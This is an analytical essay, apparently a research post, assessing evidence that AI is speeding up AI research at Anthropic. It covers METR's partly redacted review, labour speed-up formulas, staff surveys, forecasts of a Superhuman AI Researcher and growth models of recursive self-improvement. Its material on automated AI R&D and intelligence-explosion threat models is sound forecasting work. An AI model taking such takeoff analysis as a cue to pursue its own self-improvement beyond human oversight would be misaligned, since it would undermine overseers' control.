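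This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 but not its view of October 2026. A change of training method could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could now be sustaining it. METR gives this sort of account, but readers cannot check the part about AI because Anthropic removed the reasons for it. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything non-public, and METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, by an amount that is "hard to say exactly".

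METR's trustworthiness therefore matters more than usual. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who change their minds after seeing secret evidence are more credible than people who already held the view. The published numbers still support acceleration much better than they support the specific figure of 80%.

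### What Anthropic had disclosed before

METR has reviewed two sections on automated research from Anthropic's risk reports. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated, which METR later found had happened. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the other evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public.

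By August Anthropic had better measurements but published a more cautious account of them. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of 15 July, but said those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

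The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is far smaller than the error in either figure. The difference matters because the policy attaches consequences to the number 2, so a company can accurately say it has not reached 2 and still give readers the wrong impression of how close it is.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates about ten times as fast in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

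The calculation measures progress in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The growth rates of the two therefore add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If total progress has doubled to four units and the growth of computation has not sped up, computation still contributes one, so algorithms must now contribute three, triple their earlier rate.

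Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take both labour and computing power. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, using a standard economic formula called Cobb–Douglas:

rate of algorithmic progress = constant × √labour × √(computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress requires nine times as much labour, because the rate scales with the square root of labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it by assuming that the rate rises two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour.

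Another adjustment raises the figure, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the past, growth in staff and computing power made up for this. If researchers go through improvements three times as fast, they reach the harder ones sooner, but the human workforce still grows at about the old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing over the following months to maintain the new pace. Cotra settles on about ten but calls the figure very uncertain.

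"Ten times" here refers to Cotra's comparison with a company whose researchers do everything ten times faster, including reading and talking. Having ten times as many researchers would usually speed up the work less, because people have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same acceleration no matter how many people it hired.

The adjustment for harder ideas is a judgement, but the rest of the calculation fits in one formula. If AI multiplies overall progress by *a*, algorithms used to supply a share *s* of that progress, and the rate of algorithmic progress follows labour to the power *p*, then

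labour speed-up = (1 + (a − 1)/s)^(1/p).

Cotra's simplest case has *a* = 2, *s* = ½ and *p* = ½, which gives 3² = 9. The table keeps *s* at ½ and varies *a* and *p*.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up if p = ⅔ | If p = ½ | If p = ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 times | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.8 | 2.6 times | 4.2 | 6.8 | 18 |
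| 2 | 3 times | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 times | 11 | 25 | 125 |

METR would not have been surprised by a value of 1.3 or 3, and that uncertainty alone stretches the answer from 2.6 to 25 under Cotra's own formula. The row for 1.8 is based on the simplest reading of METR's 80%, as four-fifths of a doubling. When *p* is smaller, experiments matter more and labour matters less, so the same result takes more labour. The share *s* matters too. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress, they need to speed up only 2.5 times to double the total, which requires labour to speed up 6.25 times when *p* is one half. If they supplied a third, algorithms need to speed up 4 times and labour 16 times.

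The formula also assumes that extra labour always helps. If experiments were a hard limit, no amount of labour could triple algorithmic progress without more computing power. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling driven by labour already rules out the strongest versions of the view that experiments limit progress.

That argument, like Cotra's, rests on the assumption that AI caused the acceleration. If a new training method had caused all of it, the formula would still convert a doubling into a factor of nine, even though the researchers might be working no faster. The tenfold figure is therefore a prediction about Anthropic's researchers, and it needs evidence about how they work.

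### What staff say about their own speed

In October, Anthropic staff answered informal Slack polls with emoji, and their average answer put the speed-up from the company's best internal model at about 12 times. Cotra thinks this fits the predicted speed-up of 10 times surprisingly well. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The formula's answers range so widely that agreement between 10 and 12 does little to test it.

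Earlier reports were lower and also met with disbelief. A discussion on LessWrong user wunan's page cites answers from heavy users at Anthropic, with a median of 2x and a mean above 3x, and includes the suspicion that they were inflated. A later figure, for the Mythos model, was 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if this were true, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have technical staff who got four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The author thought this very unlikely. Someone who says "four times faster" may mean only the tasks they hand to AI, which are the ones it helps with most.

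The best evidence of bias in people's reports of how much time AI saves them comes from a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They took about 20% longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools were far weaker then than they are today, so the slowdown is out of date. The developers' misjudgment is still relevant, because better tools do not necessarily make people better at judging how much time they have saved.

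Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with more developers and newer tools, but could not get a reliable result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably underestimated its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it could not measure time properly for developers who ran several AI agents at once. The refusals show that developers value the tools highly, but they do not show how much faster developers work with them.

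In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed the value of their work as well as their speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR expects speed to overstate value because people use AI partly for tasks that were not worth doing before. In response to identically worded questions about different dates, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

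### What the code shows

Records of output avoid the problem of self-assessment, but more code does not necessarily mean proportionally more research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the Cobb–Douglas formula to estimate the effect on research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's work, the formula gives a research speed-up equal to the square root of the increase in code, which is √8, or about 2.8.

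Kwa found that the estimate stays close to 2.8 under a range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work, because two effects roughly cancel. If code substitutes poorly, researchers who code faster spend the time they save on other things, so only a very large gain in coding speed could have produced eight times the code. If it substitutes well, researchers spend more of their day coding, which accounts for part of the eightfold rise, so the gain per hour is smaller.

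The weak point is the assumption that the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's 2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks. Correcting for this with Kwa's middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the research speed-up to 2.1. Researchers also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that, after both corrections, the true increase in code might be nearer 2.5-fold, for a research speed-up of only 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate of the speed-up from coding agents alone was about 2.5, but others at METR disagreed with it.

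Models do not improve as fast as people write code, even when the code is useful. Brinsa points out that researchers who set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and that the result may not be worth keeping.

Cotra's formula, used in reverse, gives the overall acceleration that each of these labour estimates would explain. With equal shares and a square root, a labour speed-up of *L* multiplies overall progress by ½ + ½√L.

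| Source of the estimate | Labour speed-up | Implied speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, for March 2026 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Kwa, for April to June 2026 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic staff on Mythos | 4 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 |

Only the Slack polls, the least careful of the four estimates, show a speed-up large enough to double progress. The other estimates are older and may be out of date, because Anthropic's models improved a great deal between spring and October. But METR's figure of 1.9 is a trend over the whole year since October 2025, so a speed-up that researchers reached only at the end of that year cannot explain all of it. If Kwa's figure is about right, AI made Anthropic's overall progress roughly 1.3 times as fast in the spring, and most of the acceleration at that point came from something else. Kwa's figure could be too low,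 because it leaves out any help with work other than coding.

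## Will the speed-up grow until AI research is fully automated?

METR's estimate describes the present, but an intelligence explosion requires AI's contribution to keep growing until AI can do all of AI research, including deciding what to study. The contribution could level off before then. If AI wrote all the code and ran all the experiments but people still had to choose the experiments, research would be faster but would stop accelerating. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

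### From a 1.7-fold speed-up to dates in 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published forecasts based on it. They inferred that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, which is about what results if AI accounts for four-fifths of the 0.9 increase in METR's main estimate. Under the group's most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%.

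The group also compared the figure with *AI 2027*. Early in that scenario, AI lets the leading company make a week and a half's worth of algorithmic progress in a week. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecasts, the group reproduced the scenario in its model and found that overall progress reached 1.7 times the historical pace in about April 2027. METR's figure would put reality five months ahead of that. Yet when the group graded the scenario in August, AI's help with research was well behind the other measures. Either that help jumped in three months, or the two comparisons measured different things.

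The group then used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | What it projects forward | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | Staff reports of how much faster they work, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of tasks automated | Anthropic's graph of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
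| Speed-up per index point | The growing gain in research speed from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered full model | Simulated histories in which AI's speed-up is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research taste method estimates when AI's judgement will match that of the best human researchers if progress continues at its recent rate. It gives two dates, calculated with and without uncertainty in its parameters. The method leaves out any further acceleration, so its dates will be too late if AI's help keeps growing.

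The labour method leaves out the same feedback, and the group suspects that an exponential curve rises too slowly. But the method relies on staff's estimates of their own speed, which may be too high. It gives the latest date of any method, even though its input is the most likely to overstate the speed-up.

Anthropic's graph shows what percentage of its research tasks AI handles at each level of automation. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extended the trend and found that Claude would take the lead in Anthropic's research around the middle of 2027 and might be doing almost all of it by December. The percentage doesn't show how hard the remaining tasks are, and the projection assumes that AI will take them over at the same rate as the earlier ones.

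Each new point on the index has been adding more to research speed than the last, and the index method extends that growth. If the staff reports are accurate, the method gives a date of December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, all of the gain came within twelve months, so the growth was steeper and the date is July.

The full model instead simulates many possible histories, each with its own values for quantities such as how fast AI's research taste improves, and lets automation feed back into the pace of progress. The group kept only the histories that matched METR's figure. In the typical one of those, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is partly why the date is so early. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because AI's help then grew less steeply than in most of the histories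 that matched METR's figure.

This filter keeps histories that the forecasters themselves considered very unlikely in August. If the model failed in August because it lacks something important, such as the effect of a new training method, the surviving histories lack it too. The result is also very sensitive to the input. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put AI's contribution to overall progress at about 1.2 times. With that input, the model's default version with Kokotajlo's median settings gave about two years until takeoff.

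Drawing on these results, the group forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that any would undermine the conclusions. According to 凤凰网, they also said that a public graph supports the 1.9-fold acceleration, but that there is much less public evidence for AI's 80% share or the 1.7 derived from it.

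The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them use data from one company. The group has also changed its mind about the speed-up before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. November's forecasts assume a larger speed-up.

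### How far the inputs move the date

A simpler calculation from August shows how much such dates depend on a few guesses. Lifland and colleagues used it for the Automated Coder, the earlier milestone. It starts from how many times faster AI makes software engineers. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the calculation follows the excess over 1 and assumes that this excess doubles at regular intervals:

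months to go = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (current speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2 and a target of 20. The excess over 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At his doubling time of 5 months, that takes 21 months, which puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

Anthropic's staff surveys suggest faster growth. Reported coding speed-ups rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over normal speed rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Part of that rise came from Mythos, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, at which 4.25 doublings would take 15 months, until November 2027. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower.

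The other inputs matter too. The target of 32 below is the full model's median estimate, and 1.04 is roughly the lowest current speed-up that Kokotajlo thought possible.

| Current speed-up | Target | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
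| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Raising the target by more than half delays the date by only about four months. The date shifts by up to two years depending on how much AI is assumed to help today, so measuring that better would improve the forecast more than refining the target. If staff always overstate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but the starting point is too high and the predicted date is too early.

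Mowshowitz likewise says that with exponentials in general, small changes in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if development continued at full speed and nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

### Why no task length marks full automation

Until August, the AI Futures Project based its coding forecasts on METR's time horizon, which can be measured at a 50% or 80% success rate. The horizon has grown faster over time. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about four months.

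| Model | Success rate | Time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | About 5 hours | METR's tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | About 12 hours | METR's tests |
| Claude Mythos | 50% | About 40 hours | Estimate from Anthropic's index |
| Claude Mythos | 80% | About 6 hours | Estimate from Anthropic's index |
| Best model on 1 September 2026 | 80% | 26.7 hours | Estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index |

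The figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra expected the 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test suite had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Todd, who made the Mythos estimates, noted that the longest task in the suite took 30 hours, so the tests could not have confirmed a horizon of 40 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November.

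Even a precise measurement of AI's time horizon would not be enough to predict when AI research will be fully automated, because nobody knows how long a horizon that requires. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite length corresponds to an Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo's guess at the required length fell from three years to one after he saw a single impressive model. Many people expect the horizon to start growing faster than exponentially, since an AI that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter on Todd's essay replied that people do not work this way, since a junior developer who handles multi-week tasks well is not necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a million-line project over several years.

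Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend the whole curve overlook that some of the earlier growth was easier to achieve.

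Horizons measured on real work are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the September estimate of 26.7 hours with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own research. At 80% success, the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the estimate is 133 and 177 times as long. Comparing the same models, rather than using the best model available, gives ratios of 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

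Critics replied that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. The second objection matters a great deal because, if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, a perfect AI would only just reach the 80% threshold. OpenAI's agents look better by a looser standard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. An AI that succeeds nearly half the time on such tasks saves a lot of work, but somebody still has to check everything it produces.

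### The last tasks

OpenAI's figures also differ greatly between kinds of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The tasks AI does poorly can limit how much it speeds up research overall. If AI did 90% of a researcher's work instantly and none of the rest, the researcher would be ten times as fast. AI would have to do 95% of the work to make the researcher twenty times as fast, and 99% to make them a hundred times as fast.

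Researchers can partly avoid this limit by moving to projects that need more of what AI does well. But some of the remaining work is deciding which projects are worth doing, and the evidence on how well AI can do that is mixed. In August Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that METR tried a task without checkable answers, asking models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so METR's result bears directly on the Superhuman AI Researcher. But it covers only one kind of task, and the result can change quickly when models improve this fast.

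The AI Futures Project's model assumes that full automation will eventually happen. In Lifland and colleagues' August version, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so the curve eventually passes full automation. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always do some important tasks better. Lifland and colleagues call that unrealistic, and over a long enough period they are probably right. But the choice of ceiling affects how quickly AI takes over the last few tasks, and data from the middle of an S-shaped curve are of little use for predicting its end. Halstead worried that AI's honesty and judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill and so hold back even coding.

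OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, somewhat later than the November forecasts. That system would still work under human supervision, so it could fall short of a Superhuman AI Researcher. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

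### A short series and a rival cause

If AI progress is feeding on itself, measures of AI ability should rise along a curve that keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested for this by fitting several curves to four such measures and checking how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures had sped up since 2023, but two straight lines, the second steeper, predicted them best. This suggests that progress sped up once rather than continuously, a change Epoch AI links to reasoning models.

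METR's newer trend includes internal models that no public measure covers, but it spans only a year at one company. It also has fewer independent points than appear on the graph. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, probably because they are versions of the same underlying model. A year of data can show that progress has sped up, but it can hardly show whether the pace is now steady or still rising, and the forecasts for 2027 depend on which it is.

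The index is another weakness, because its points have no fixed meaning outside the benchmarks that define it. Todd found that Mythos was roughly on trend when outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale, but represented six months of progress in about two months on Anthropic's own version. Lifland and colleagues convert between index points and effective compute, which assumes that a single number can summarise ability. They call that idea "increasingly fraught".

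Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, later argued that many people had revised their forecasts too far. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation but not in the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. According to a model by Greenblatt, if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks this computing power very likely did grow faster, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

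Tadepalli also doubts the large labour speed-ups. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than lose its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a labour speed-up of about 1.3 and an overall progress speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

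A smaller contribution from AI would undermine the filtered model most, because that model takes the 1.7 as given. The research taste method would still hold, since it assumes only that the recent pace continues, whatever the cause. But if much of that pace came from extra computing power for experiments, it will last only as long as companies can keep adding chips.

### Chips and money

Some of the inputs are growing at rates that cannot last. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that this is the growth rate of OpenAI researchers' use, valued at the prices customers pay. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth a day. Twelve more doublings would raise that to $94 million a day per researcher. Companies can offset part of this increase by making models cheaper to run, but they will have to ration agents long before then.

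Chips were already becoming scarcer in the spring. The cost of renting computing power usually falls by about 30% a year as chips improve, but Todd found that it had risen by 30% in four months. Expensive chips make research harder to scale, but they also suggest that AI has become useful enough for customers to bid up the price, which attracts investment in more chips.

Revenue pays for much of this growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. In the first three months of 2026 it grew at a pace equivalent to 81-fold a year, which Todd thought unsustainable because there was not enough computing power to serve the demand. In August the AI Futures Project assumed that growth would soon slow from tenfold, and its median estimate of the current rate was five- to sevenfold a year. Two more years of tenfold growth would take Anthropic's annualised revenue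 from September's $65 billion to $6.5 trillion. Even fivefold growth would take it to $1.6 trillion in that time.

Money alone is also not enough, since new data centres need chips, electricity and permission to build. Lifland and Kokotajlo already allowed for slower growth in computing power when they recalculated the dates of the takeoff in *AI 2027*. Halstead, however, noted that the August model still used investment figures from the previous December and that he had since become more optimistic about spending.

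The formula from Cotra's estimate gives a rough idea of what slower growth in computing power would do. Suppose everyone expects computing power to grow fourfold a year, with training computation contributing one unit of progress a year and better algorithms three. If computing power only doubles each year, training computation contributes half a unit. Algorithms also improve more slowly, because after a year researchers have half the computing power they expected for experiments. By then, progress on algorithms has fallen to √½, or 71%, of the expected rate. A milestone that was 12 months away would take about 17.

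The shortfall compounds, so after three years computing power would be an eighth of what people had expected, and algorithms would improve at about 35% of the expected rate. By this estimate, a milestone expected in three years would take nearly eight. That exaggerates the delay, because researchers who progress more slowly also use up the easy improvements more slowly. On the other hand, it ignores the AI researchers, which run on the same chips. A shortage of chips, power or money would therefore do little to stop a Superhuman AI Researcher that is less than a year away, but it could delay one due in 2030 by several years.

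## Would automated research accelerate itself?

Automating all AI research at a company may still not cause an intelligence explosion. Automated researchers would find improvements faster than people did, but also use up the easy ones faster. If the remaining problems got harder more quickly than the AI workforce grew, progress would speed up once and then slow down. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that an explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or the feedback loop meets a bottleneck.

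Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as human staff and chips for training. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that would go to infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines the term more loosely, as AI compressing years of advances into months or less.

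### A growth model

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how little computation it needs, so that *A* doubles when the same result takes half the computation. Let *E* be research effort. A simple model of progress is

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*).

The constant *k* sets the units. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.8, then after software has doubled, the same effort produces only 57% of the earlier growth rate.

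While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as the company can hire. After full automation, the researchers are programs running on chips, so doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. *E* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*a* − *b*). Progress accelerates if *a* exceeds *b*, continues at a steady exponential rate if they are equal, and slows if *a* is smaller.

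But researchers also need chips for experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce less than doubles research effort, so *E* rises as *A*^*s*, with *s* below 1. Progress then accelerates only if *s* × *a* exceeds *b*. The table shows two cases with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, in which the first doubling of software after automation takes six months.

| | Labour is all that matters (s = 1) | Labour and experiments matter equally (s = ½) |
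|---|---|---|
| Margin, s × a − b | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 87% | 123% |
| Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 2.9 years | 15 years |
| Long run | All later doublings fit within 3.9 years | Progress continues but keeps slowing |

Each doubling takes 87%, or 2^(−0.2), as long as the last, so the times add up to a finite total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. Software cannot improve infinitely, so the exponents must change or improvement must hit some limit before then. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) describes a famous 1960 model that extended world population growth in the same way and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

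Superintelligence is still possible in the right-hand column, where software also improves a thousandfold but takes 15 years to do so. The acceleration in the left-hand column is gentle, since the pace doubles only after software has improved 32-fold. For a year's progress to take a month, software would have to improve by a factor of 12^5, or about 250,000, so the amount of room for improvement matters a great deal.

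Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimated that room partly by asking interviewees to guess. One of the two later agreed with a critic that the uncertainty was much wider than their simulations allowed. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

### Measuring the returns to research

Researchers can estimate the ratio *a*/*b* without knowing either exponent. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in effort must exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find, so

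*a* × growth rate of effort = *b* × growth rate of software.

The ratio *a*/*b*, called the returns to research, is therefore the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If the ratio is above 1 and labour is the only input that matters, automated research accelerates.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that AI's efficiency at a fixed task has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92 and 0.86, gives 1.07. The table compares this ratio with other estimates that Tadepalli collected. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied several kinds of software, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied language models and computer vision. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, gave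 only a range.

| Source | Central estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Eth and Davidson | None | 1–4 | Several domains |

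Estimates from a single study can support opposite answers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the chess figure from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho because chess has the most readily available data, and calls the study's overall evidence inconclusive. *GATE* (2025), which describes Epoch AI's economic model of automation, takes about 1.25 from the same study as a typical value across domains. Progress fizzles if AI research resembles computer chess but accelerates if it resembles the typical domain.

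The estimates also measure efficiency differently. Most use the computation needed to train a model. Tadepalli argues that the computation needed to run a model matters more, because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. The best evidence on this comes from the prices of a few open models over a short period, and would give returns of about 1.36 by itself. Tadepalli combined it with three estimates based on training, which lowered the result to 1.07.

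Another problem is that few companies have disclosed how much computation they used to train models since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates that, at the largest scales, the training computation needed for a given result falls 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The next table converts these estimates into returns, using their assumption that research effort has been tripling each year.

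| Yearly fall in computation needed | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The last column follows a test that Cunningham and colleagues devised using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If returns are 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, so each point must raise effort by roughly 15%. If returns are higher, a smaller increase is enough.

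Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when coding agents were new, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as its staff reported, their productivity rose only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger. But if efficiency improves tenfold a year, the loop needs a productivity gain of only 7% per point to sustain itself, so 9% would be enough.

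The 9% is also an average, and most of the gain came late in the period. In the seven months when reported coding speeds rose from 1.25 to 4 times normal, the gain was about 13% per point if the index rose at its usual 15 points a year, or about 7% if it rose at 29 points a year, as Anthropic's internal version did. Total research effort rises by less than coding speed does, so we can't tell from either figure whether the loop has reached the threshold.

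### When more researchers cannot replace a better one

The simple model treats the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI can do only some research tasks, and people must do the rest. Progress accelerates if the share of tasks that AI can do and its efficiency at those tasks both increase fast enough.

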